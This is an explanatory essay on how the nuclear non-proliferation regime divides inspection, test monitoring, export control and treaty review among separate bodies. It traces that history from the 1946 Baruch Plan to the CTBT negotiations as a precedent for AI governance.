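# The Division of Functions in the Nuclear Regime as a Precedent for AI Governance

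## What are the separate nuclear bodies, and what does each one do?

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, organizations and informal arrangements through which states try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its central text is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, but no single institution runs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material. The organization set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), known as the CTBTO, monitors the world for nuclear test explosions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of exporting states, agrees on rules for nuclear exports. The NPT's parties meet in a review conference, normally every five years, to assess how the treaty is working. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly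 overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single authority over them. Functional division is the practice of giving different tasks to different institutions.

### Why control starts with the material

A nuclear bomb needs atoms that split when hit by a neutron and release more neutrons. In practice, two materials work, uranium-235 and plutonium, and both are hard to get. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium has to be made from uranium inside a reactor and then chemically extracted from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. One weapon needs only about 10 to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90 per cent, or 5 to 8 kilograms of plutonium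 for a simple device, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

The civil nuclear industry uses the same kinds of plants as weapons programmes. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the centrifuges that produce it can also enrich it to weapons grade. Half the work of enriching natural uranium from 0.7 to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 13.5 per cent. Reactors can also serve both purposes. Leaving fuel in for a long time produces cheap electricity but poor plutonium for bombs, so an operator who wants weapons plutonium removes the fuel after two to six months. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and produced both power and weapon-usable plutonium. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation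 Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. An inspector therefore learns little from the existence of a plant and has to track the material and how the operator runs the plant.

### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The deal depends on three articles in the text, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

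Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. It also forbids any party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to these states unless safeguards cover the material. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchanging technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. States without nuclear weapons therefore give up the bomb and accept inspections in return for access to civil technology and a promise that the armed states will negotiate on disarmament.

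Institutional support for the three promises is very uneven. Professional inspectors verify compliance with Article III, but Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. The treaty also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards.

### The four bodies

The table compares the four bodies. The staff figures are approximate, and the membership and budget figures for the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission and the NSG are from 2025.

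| | IAEA | CTBTO Preparatory Commission | NSG | NPT review conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1957 | 1996 | 1975 | First met in 1975 |
| Legal basis | Its own Statute, plus safeguards agreements with states | Resolution of the states that signed the CTBT | None; voluntary guidelines | Article VIII of the NPT |
| Members | Just over 180 states | 187 signatory states | 48 governments | 191 NPT parties, counting North Korea |
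| Decision rule | Board of 35: simple majority, two-thirds for the budget | Consensus first, then two-thirds on substance | Consensus | Consensus first, then two-thirds on substance |
| Staff | About 2,500 | Roughly 300 | None | None of its own |
| Budget | €442.1 million (regular, 2026) | Roughly $130 million a year | None | Cost of the meetings only |
| Question | Has this state's civil nuclear material stayed in peaceful use? | Has anyone set off a nuclear explosion? | On what terms may a supplier sell this item? | Are the parties keeping the treaty as a whole? |

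**The IAEA** is older than the NPT. Its Statute, reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), dates from October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. Its first stated aim is to spread the benefits of atomic energy. The NPT's drafters later made the agency the treaty's inspector. That explains some oddities of membership. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but never joined the NPT, while North Korea is outside the IAEA.

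All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Most of the power lies with the Board of Governors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the Board's growth from 23 members to 35. The outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next one, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

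Safeguards work a little like a financial audit. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps running accounts of it. Inspectors count and measure the material and compare their findings with the accounts, while seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. An audit of declared material can miss a secret plant, so states can also sign an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had Additional Protocols.

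The protocol allows the IAEA to conclude, after a long evaluation, that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, which the agency calls the "broader conclusion". Without the protocol, it can say only that declared material is where it should be. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

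The IAEA does this work on a modest budget. Its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, about 39 per cent of the operating budget. The total regular budget stayed at its 2025 level in cash terms. The draft update for 2027 froze it again, which the developing countries' group, G-77 (2026), described as a further cut of 3.8 per cent. Members also pay late. EEAS's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) records that in June 2026 the agency had only enough cash to last until mid-August, and more than half its members had not yet paid their contributions.

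Inspectors also need a state to let them in. After the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA went almost a year without access to any of the bombed facilities (IAEA, 2026). It could no longer verify the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it had previously tracked there.

**The CTBTO** does not formally exist yet. The CTBT bans all nuclear test explosions, but it becomes binding only once 44 named states have ratified it, and some have not. In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission, based in Vienna, to build the monitoring system in advance. Its stations record tremors in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive particles and gases. Analysts in Vienna combine the signals, estimate where and when an event took place, and send the results to all member states. The IAEA's Board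 can formally find that a state has broken its obligations, but the commission only supplies data, and governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

**The Nuclear Suppliers Group** has even less formal structure. It began as a meeting of a few exporting governments after India's 1974 nuclear test, and it has no treaty, headquarters or staff; Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. Its members agree on two sets of guidelines, one for specifically nuclear goods and one for dual-use goods such as certain machine tools. Each government then writes the guidelines into its own export law and decides each licence itself, so the group never approves or blocks an individual sale. Because the group works by consensus, any one member can stop a change to the rules or keep an applicant out. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards on nuclear exports, and the group's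 guidelines specify the items covered and the further conditions.

**The review conference** is a meeting, though it sounds like the treaty's governing body. The NPT has no secretariat, executive council or permanent staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by comparison, created a standing organization with its own inspectors. The most recent review conference, a four-week meeting under a Vietnamese president, opened in New York on 27 April 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Review Conference*.

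The draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) give the conference only a limited apparatus. It has a temporary secretariat, whose listed duties include interpreting speeches, translating and circulating documents, and keeping recordings, but not gathering evidence about whether states comply. The participating states share the costs. Three main committees roughly follow the three parts of the bargain: disarmament in the first, safeguards in the second and peaceful uses in the third.

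Under the rules, delegates must make every effort to reach consensus before voting on substantive matters. If they fail, the president must wait 48 hours and try again, after which a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the participating states. In practice the parties treat consensus as a requirement, so a single government can block a final document, as Russia did in 2022. Even an agreed document carries little more than political weight, because the conference cannot order anyone to do anything.

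### From a finding in Vienna to a decision in New York

None of the four can punish a state in any serious way. The IAEA comes closest. Its Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and ask for the return of materials it supplied, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties may matter little to a state that has decided to build a bomb. Only the UN Security Council can impose anything stronger, such as binding sanctions, so the case has to pass from one institution to another.

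Article XII.C of the Statute lays out the route:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to put it right at once.
4. The Board reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

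A second provision, Article III.B.4, requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, even if no one has found a breach. The Board invoked both provisions in a single resolution on Iran in September 2005, as an Arms Control Association analysis points out.

The Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it sets no deadline. The Statute reads as if finding and reporting a breach were one continuous procedure, but in Iran's case the Board made two separate political decisions. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of years of poor cooperation over nuclear material at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Reporting the breach to the Council took a second resolution, which the Board passed almost fifteen months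 later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

The voting rules also change when a case moves from the Board to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against both resolutions and lost, because they have one vote each on the Board. On the Council each has a veto, and Murphy judged concrete action there unlikely for that reason. The Council's five permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so a state that one of them supports has some protection on the Council that it lacks on the Board. The Board decides whether a state kept its safeguards agreement, which is mostly a matter of evidence, while the Council decides whether the situation threatens international peace and what to do about it. The Council has no obligation to act on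 the Board's finding.

Referrals have been rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Their outcomes varied widely. The Board reported Libya to the Council in 2004 for information only, because Libya had already agreed to dismantle its programme. It reported Syria in 2011, and the Council took no action.

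The handover from the Board to the Council is an example of a seam, a point where one body's task ends and it must pass information or a decision to another. A gap is a task that no body has. For example, no institution has the job of settling whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, announced in 2003, was legally valid. Governments still disagree about it, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea among the 191 parties and notes the dispute. The IAEA rules on safeguards agreements, the Security Council deals with threats to peace, and the review conference has avoided the question; for years the chairs of NPT meetings kept the country's nameplate in their own custody. A seam can fail because the second body refuses to act or acts late, and states can try to repair it by changing the procedure. To fill a gap, the same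 states would have to agree on a new mandate.

People who design institutions for AI study this arrangement because they face a similar choice between creating one agency to inspect, monitor, control exports and judge compliance, and dividing that work among several bodies. They can draw on the nuclear regime's nearly seventy years of experience with the second option, including the gaps between the bodies' responsibilities.

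## Was the division of labour planned?

The first official plans for nuclear control, which the United States proposed in 1946, gave nearly every task to one world organization. The Soviet Union rejected them, and states then created the present set of bodies one at a time over almost sixty years, without an overall plan. That does not necessarily make the division an accident, because governments thought carefully about most of the parts.

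### One authority, from the mine to the reactor

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare the American position, and David Lilienthal, head of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, led its technical consultants. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote much of their report, which appeared in March.

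According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and hold the stockpiles. It would build and run all the plants that separate uranium isotopes and all the large reactors that produce plutonium. It would also do research, including on atomic explosives. Nations could run small research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and in time operate power stations, but only under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. That fuel would be "denatured", meaning diluted with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs without difficult further processing.

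The consultants expected to need little formal inspection, and they rejected an agency that would only inspect. Their reasons are an early case against dividing the work. If private uranium mining is legal, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the owner intends, whereas if only the Authority may mine, any private mine is a violation. The Authority could also design its plants so that diversion is easy to spot, and avoid mining deposits that would be hard to audit. The consultants expected good engineers and physicists to join a body that developed the technology, and doubted that a pure police force would attract them. They also argued that only people working at the frontier of the field would notice when a discovery moved the line between safe and dangerous activities.

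Even this plan limited centralization. The consultants wanted nations to keep control of everything that security did not require the Authority to run. In their chapter on organization, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, they suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the combination of ownership, licensing, inspection and research. He was less enthusiastic about denaturing, which he thought the public had overrated as a safety measure.

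Baruch's main addition was punishment. The March report did not address enforcement or the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully obstructing its work, and he asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the punishment as automatic. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

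The two texts start from similar estimates of how long a country would need to arm itself and draw opposite conclusions. The consultants thought that a country which seized the plants on its soil would need a year or more to build enough weapons to affect a war. They planned to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a seizure would alert the others, who would have similar facilities and a year to prepare their defence. Baruch estimated that such a country might have a first bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and concluded that the Council would have no time for a long debate.

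He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that simply banned atomic weapons. In a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he objected that the American plan postponed the ban indefinitely while the United States went on making bombs and tried to secure a monopoly. He argued that giving up the veto would break the UN Charter and assume from the outset that the great powers were the most likely to cheat. Moscow also feared that the Americans would dominate the new Authority, as Roehrlich (2018) recounts in *Negotiating Verification*.

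At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the next step. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, by early 1947 the plan had no chance of taking effect.

Softer wording on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Baruch's clause gave Moscow a good public argument against it, but Stalin had other reasons to refuse. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The cables collected in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added international inspection to their position in November 1946, after Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking its absence. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain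 Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The Soviet counter-proposals deserve more attention than they usually get, because the later regime largely resembles them. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting states keep their own nuclear plants, with an international commission inspecting them periodically and carrying out special inspections where it suspected a violation. Roehrlich notes that Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who later worked with the IAEA, called this "a forerunner to the NPT". Western governments replied that such inspections would miss secret plants.

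Gromyko also proposed a division of authority. He accepted that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority under its own rules, but he wanted sanctions to stay with the Security Council, subject to the veto. The IAEA's Board and the Council now divide the work in much the same way. The resemblance does not prove influence, but it suggests that authority is divided at this point because great powers are more willing to let others inspect and judge than to let them punish.

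### What states built instead

The table gives the main steps after 1946. Where no single shock stands out, the delay runs from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks.

| Starting point | Body or rule that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | IAEA, July 1957 | Over 3½ years |
| Fallout from the Bravo test, March 1954; Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | Over 9 years; about 9 months |
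| No single shock; Irish proposal at the UN, 1958 | NPT, July 1968 | Almost 10 years |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | NSG, 1975 | About a year |
| Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, mid-1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | Almost 6 years |
| No single shock; talks open, January 1994 | CTBT, September 1996 | Over 2½ years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Proliferation Security Initiative, May 2003 | 20 months |
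| The same attacks; exposure of the Khan network, winter 2003–04 | Security Council Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Over 2½ years; a few months |

**The IAEA** was first proposed as a lender of nuclear material rather than an inspectorate. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device and disarmament talks had stalled. An Eisenhower administration paper in the document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, presents the president's speech to the UN that December as his answer to the stalemate over Baruch's plan. Eisenhower proposed a new agency that would hold nuclear material given by the advanced states and lend it out for medicine, farming and power. He had discussed the idea with only a few advisers, and said one of its advantages was that it avoided disputes over worldwide inspection.

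Officials took up inspection again because they began to worry about what recipients would do with the material. In August 1955 scientists from six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion. The Americans brought a plan to tag fuel with radioactive tracers, hastily drafted in a hotel room. The meeting agreed on no technical solution, but it did produce a political formula under which the agency would inspect only material it had supplied. A state would therefore accept inspectors as a condition of a contract. Roehrlich argues that the setting of such talks helped shape the result. At Geneva, for example, the delegates kept disarmament and other large political questions off the agenda.

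The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency neither foresaw nor ruled out a worldwide role for it in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Roehrlich, as quoted by Reyes (2024) in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*. The law review article *Atoms for Peace* reports that eighty-two states attended the 1956 conference on the agency's Statute and that seventy signed it on 26 October. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace* notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and did not carry out a safeguards inspection until 1962.

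**The partial test ban** resulted from years of public alarm about fallout and, more immediately, from the Cuban missile crisis. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, spread fallout over inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew, and formal talks on a ban opened in 1958, but the two sides could not agree on inspections to check for underground tests. The missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both the American and Soviet governments. The following summer, after less than two weeks of final talks in Moscow, they set aside the dispute over underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty created no organization, and each side relied on its own instruments to detect cheating.

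**The NPT** took a decade to negotiate. Ireland first raised the idea at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed a version of it in 1961. China's first nuclear test in 1964 added urgency, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not table matching drafts until August 1967. They left the safeguards article blank because West European governments wanted to protect the inspections already run by Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The final text met their concern by making the IAEA responsible for verification while letting states sign safeguards agreements as a group.

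The IAEA was the convenient choice to inspect for the NPT because it had trained staff and members from both Cold War blocs. Its membership was wide partly because states had joined for technical help, and this later gave safeguards a broad reach, as Buns explains in her review of Roehrlich's book (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*). Buns also stresses that the IAEA became central to non-proliferation only when the NPT gave it this role.

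**The Additional Protocol** repaired a weakness that some of those governments had built into the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members when they negotiated it in 1970 and 1971. According to David Fischer's official history of the IAEA, the Euratom delegations succeeded in confining the agreement to nuclear material and limiting inspectors' access. Routine inspection therefore concentrated on material that states had declared.

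Iraq, an NPT party, exploited this. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights there than any safeguards agreement did, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex where the IAEA regularly checked declared material. Western delegates had raised this objection to the Soviet plan in the 1940s.

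The Board first responded by affirming in 1992 that the agency could already demand special inspections at undeclared sites, but North Korea refused one in 1993. The secretariat then began a reform programme, and in May 1997 the Board approved the model protocol. States that sign it must report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to many more places, often at a day's notice.

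Lawyers disagree about how much of this was new. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, has argued that the ordinary agreement already entitled the agency to check for undeclared material. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) argues that her reading conflicts with what states and IAEA officials commonly understood before the Gulf War, and with their later effort to extend the agency's authority. Fischer's account of the 1971 bargain supports the response on what governments wanted at the time, but does not settle what the agreement's text allows.

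**Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative** dealt with people and companies, which the NPT largely leaves to governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also worried about Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

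Both measures were proposed before the exposure of Khan's network, which is usually said to have triggered them. President George W. Bush announced the Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting suspect cargoes, in May 2003. Five months earlier the Spanish navy had stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and had to let it go because no law forbade the delivery. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that September. The seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which helped to expose Khan's network, came in October. Khan's public confession in February 2004 probably eased the resolution's adoption that April.

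Resolution 1540 requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring such weapons and to control sensitive materials and exports. A Council committee reviews national reports but has no inspectors. The Initiative has even less formal structure, with no treaty or secretariat.

### How far the crises explain the result

Five of the eight steps in the table followed a shock, and none was part of a general plan. Governments also added new arrangements without replacing the old ones. The IAEA gained duties in 1968 and powers in 1997, and the Security Council added a committee in 2004, but governments never reconsidered which body should do what.

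Nuclear history contains so many alarms that almost any agreement came shortly after one, which weakens the crisis explanation. Some of the worst alarms also produced no new institution. When India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests, but no new body followed. After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, but the parties never changed the treaty's rules on leaving. The delays after a shock also range from a few months to more than nine years, so a shock alone predicts little about when states will act.

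When new tasks arose, governments chose where to put them. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, but gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. In 2004 the United States sought a Security Council resolution because it could bind every state at once, whereas a treaty would have taken years and bound only the states that joined. Several governments complained that fifteen states were legislating for the rest. For interceptions at sea, the United States preferred to work with a group of willing partners, which required no vote in any UN body.

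In political science, a critical juncture is a moment when a shock loosens the usual constraints and allows a choice between several paths, after which the chosen path becomes hard to leave. *Critical junctures, developmental pathways, and incremental change in security institutions* (Solingen and Wan, 2016) brings this idea to security studies, which had mostly ignored it. The idea fits the history of safeguards well. Eisenhower's agency already existed for other purposes, so it was the obvious inspector in 1968. The 1971 agreement then limited what the agency could do, and by 1997 so many states had signed that agreement that reformers offered a voluntary addition instead of reopening it.

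The NPT fits less well, since no single moment opened the way to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that a slower change made the treaty possible, as each superpower became vulnerable to the other and both came to benefit from keeping nuclear weapons from other states. That situation did not exist in 1946, when only one country had the bomb.

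Roehrlich herself concludes that consent mattered more than crises. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* (published under Röhrlich, the German spelling of her name), she writes that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. This accounts for the quiet steps as well as the dramatic ones, and it explains why ownership of the mines never came up for negotiation again after 1947. It is also consistent with states choosing a less convenient option. When negotiators drafted the CTBT in the 1990s, the IAEA had been running inspections for three decades, but they decided to set up a separate organization in the same city.

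## Why did test-ban verification get its own organization instead of going to the IAEA?

Negotiators could have given test-ban verification to the IAEA, which asked for the work. Talks on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that then had 38 member states and decided by consensus. The IAEA made four submissions to the negotiators, but by February 1996 its bid had failed.

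Some objections to the IAEA were technical, chiefly that it lacked experience with earthquake data. Others concerned which states would decide whether a country had broken the ban. This second concern explains the design of the new organization well, but explains less well why it could not have been a department of the IAEA, as the agency proposed.

Safeguards inspectors mostly work at known sites, whereas a test-ban monitor must detect an event that could happen anywhere, including inside the nuclear-weapon states, and tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Instruments can do much of this from a distance, but some cases require a visit before the evidence fades. In a 1994 report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the physicist Patricia Lewis wrote that inspectors should measure aftershocks within about two weeks, and ideally within hours.

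### The drafts

Sweden alone proposed three different arrangements in ten years. The table compares them with two rival drafts and the final treaty.

| Text | Who verifies | How an on-site inspection starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1983 | States, with their own instruments, through joint committees and a secretariat | Only if the suspected state agrees, and up to a month after that |
| Sweden, 1991 | A new organization | At a state's request, within seven days |
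| Draft amendment to the 1963 partial test ban, 1991 | A new, autonomous authority | At a state's request or on the authority's own initiative |
| Sweden, 1993 | The IAEA | By decision of the IAEA's Board |
| Australia, 1994 | A small new organization that can hire the IAEA | At a state's request, unless the Director-General or three-quarters of the council reject it as frivolous or abusive |
| CTBT, 1996 | The CTBTO | By at least 30 votes in a council of 51 |

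The 1983 draft was cheap and avoided a large bureaucracy. Lewis thought Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union would have accepted something like it if their test-ban talks of 1977–80 had succeeded. It suited a treaty among three powers with good instruments of their own, but not one open to all states. States exchanged earthquake data freely but not satellite images, and Lewis expected some parties to have no access to the images at all. A state accused of falsifying its data would also have found it hard to disprove the charge. By 1994 most negotiators wanted a central body that could give every party usable information.

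In June 1993 Sweden proposed that this body should be the IAEA. The Conference on Disarmament printed Sweden's text as *Draft Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1993). Under the draft, a state that suspected a test would send its evidence to the agency's Director General, who would take a request for an inspection to the Board of Governors. If the Board voted for an inspection, the suspected state would have to comply. The Board would report any findings to the UN Security Council and decide on technical amendments to the treaty's protocols.

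In March 1994, Australia proposed a small separate organization in Vienna that could pay the IAEA for technical, administrative and conference services. It would coordinate monitoring stations without owning them, and it would call inspectors from a roster instead of employing a large permanent corps. Lewis judged this a good compromise between cost, speed and equal treatment, though she warned that inspectors who rarely work together make poor teams.

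### The IAEA's bid

On 16 February 1994, Mohamed ElBaradei, then an assistant director general of the IAEA and later its head, presented the agency's case for verifying a test ban. *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Arms Control* (Timerbaev and Welsh, 1994) summarises his argument. He said the work would conform with the agency's Statute, which mentions disarmament, and that the agency already had broad technical and administrative experience. With extra money, he argued, it could do the job, probably sooner and more cheaply than a new body.

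Lewis examined each area of claimed expertise. The IAEA knew how to measure radioactivity in the air and had laboratories that could analyse samples from an inspection. It had sent out everything from single inspectors to a team of 30 in Iraq. Its seismic work was limited to siting studies for nuclear plants in the Mediterranean region, some monitoring of local earthquakes and recruiting seismologists. Lewis also noted that ElBaradei did not address how quickly the agency could respond to a request for an inspection.

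She found the practical advantages more attractive. The IAEA already had a building and working administrative services, whereas the organization for the new Chemical Weapons Convention had lost time over leases and appointments. She still had doubts, because the agency had little spare office space and the Swedish plan involved an estimated 100 pages of seismic notifications a day, so the agency might have needed new premises anyway.

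The IAEA made a more ambitious argument in its last submission, in December 1995, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by ACRONYM, a disarmament group that followed the talks. The agency argued that its safeguards already checked that states without nuclear weapons did not divert material to any explosive device, and therefore not to a test, so a test ban could easily build on them.

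The IAEA already applied comprehensive safeguards in the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, but those states were the least likely to test. The five nuclear-weapon states, and India, Israel and Pakistan outside the NPT, had no such safeguards, so the agency would have had little existing work to build on where a test was most likely.

The December paper also admitted that the agency had no particular expertise in detecting underwater sound or very low-frequency sound in the air, two methods the treaty's monitoring system would use. The agency wanted the test-ban body to be one of its departments, under the general authority of its Director General but with a separate budget and some autonomy.

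### How strong were the objections?

Critics stressed that the IAEA had little experience interpreting seismic data, and none on the scale a global test ban required. They were right, but a new organization would have had no experience either. The expertise lay with the Group of Scientific Experts, an international team that had worked on the problem for years under the Conference on Disarmament. By August 1995 it was running a trial network of 37 primary and 75 auxiliary seismic stations, which sent data to a centre in Virginia, according to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). Negotiators could have attached that network to the IAEA or to a new organization, so it removed one of the IAEA's claimed advantages but gave no reason to prefer a new organization.

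Giving verification to the IAEA would have cost less than creating a separate organization, though how much less was uncertain. Arnett, in *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, reports estimates of $100 million to set up the verification authority and $60–80 million a year to run it. The IAEA conceded that the monitoring stations and the data centre would need their own funding whichever organization ran them. It could save money only on management and administration, and it would have charged overheads of 13 to 22 per cent.

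The Board was a more serious problem. It had 35 seats, so most parties to a worldwide treaty would have had no vote on whether to inspect a suspected test, and some Board members might never join the treaty. When the UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT in September 1996, India and Libya voted against it and Cuba, Lebanon and Syria abstained. All five had been on the Board in 1993–94. India has never signed the treaty, but under the Swedish draft it could have voted, as a Board member, to send inspectors to countries that had signed.

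Roland Timerbaev, who had represented the Soviet Union and then Russia at the IAEA, knew that Board members outside the NPT already took part in decisions about NPT safeguards. If parties to the test ban disliked that, he and Welsh wrote, they could give an autonomous IAEA unit its own governing body. The NPT precedent is weaker than it looks, because NPT safeguards bind only states without nuclear weapons, while a test-ban inspection could be aimed at the great powers. But a separate governing body would have fully answered the complaint about the Board.

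Critics' remaining objection, according to Lewis, was that the IAEA was still struggling to adjust from the Cold War to a new political order, and that a new organization would be healthier. The inspectors' failure in Iraq was then only three years old. It is hard to say how much weight negotiators gave this.

### How the proposal failed

Few countries ever backed Sweden, and ACRONYM's 1995 report names only Brazil and Egypt. Lewis wrote that the IAEA option lost much of its support in the first months of 1994, and that Australia's plan was gaining support by July.

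The official draft of September 1995, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995), still had several options in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The new organization could entrust verification to the IAEA by agreement, or work with the agency and delegate to it as much as was sensible. According to a footnote, some delegations wanted the organization to be completely independent. One delegation refused to choose until it saw a cost comparison.

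All these versions included a separate treaty organization with its own conference of all parties, and most also gave it an executive council. So by then negotiators had largely dropped the Swedish idea of letting the IAEA's Board govern the test ban. They had not yet settled whether the IAEA would do the technical work.

ACRONYM reports that the United States and China had strongly opposed giving the IAEA full responsibility for verifying the test ban, while most states were undecided. After the agency's December paper, the United States seemed ready to accept an autonomous department within the IAEA, but too few other states agreed. Sweden and Egypt withdrew the IAEA proposal in February 1996.

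Australia preferred a separate body that would contract work to the IAEA. It argued that this would draw on the agency's expertise while avoiding the legal, political and financial problems of making it responsible for the treaty. ACRONYM records the American and Chinese opposition without explaining it, so any account of the two countries' motives is inference.

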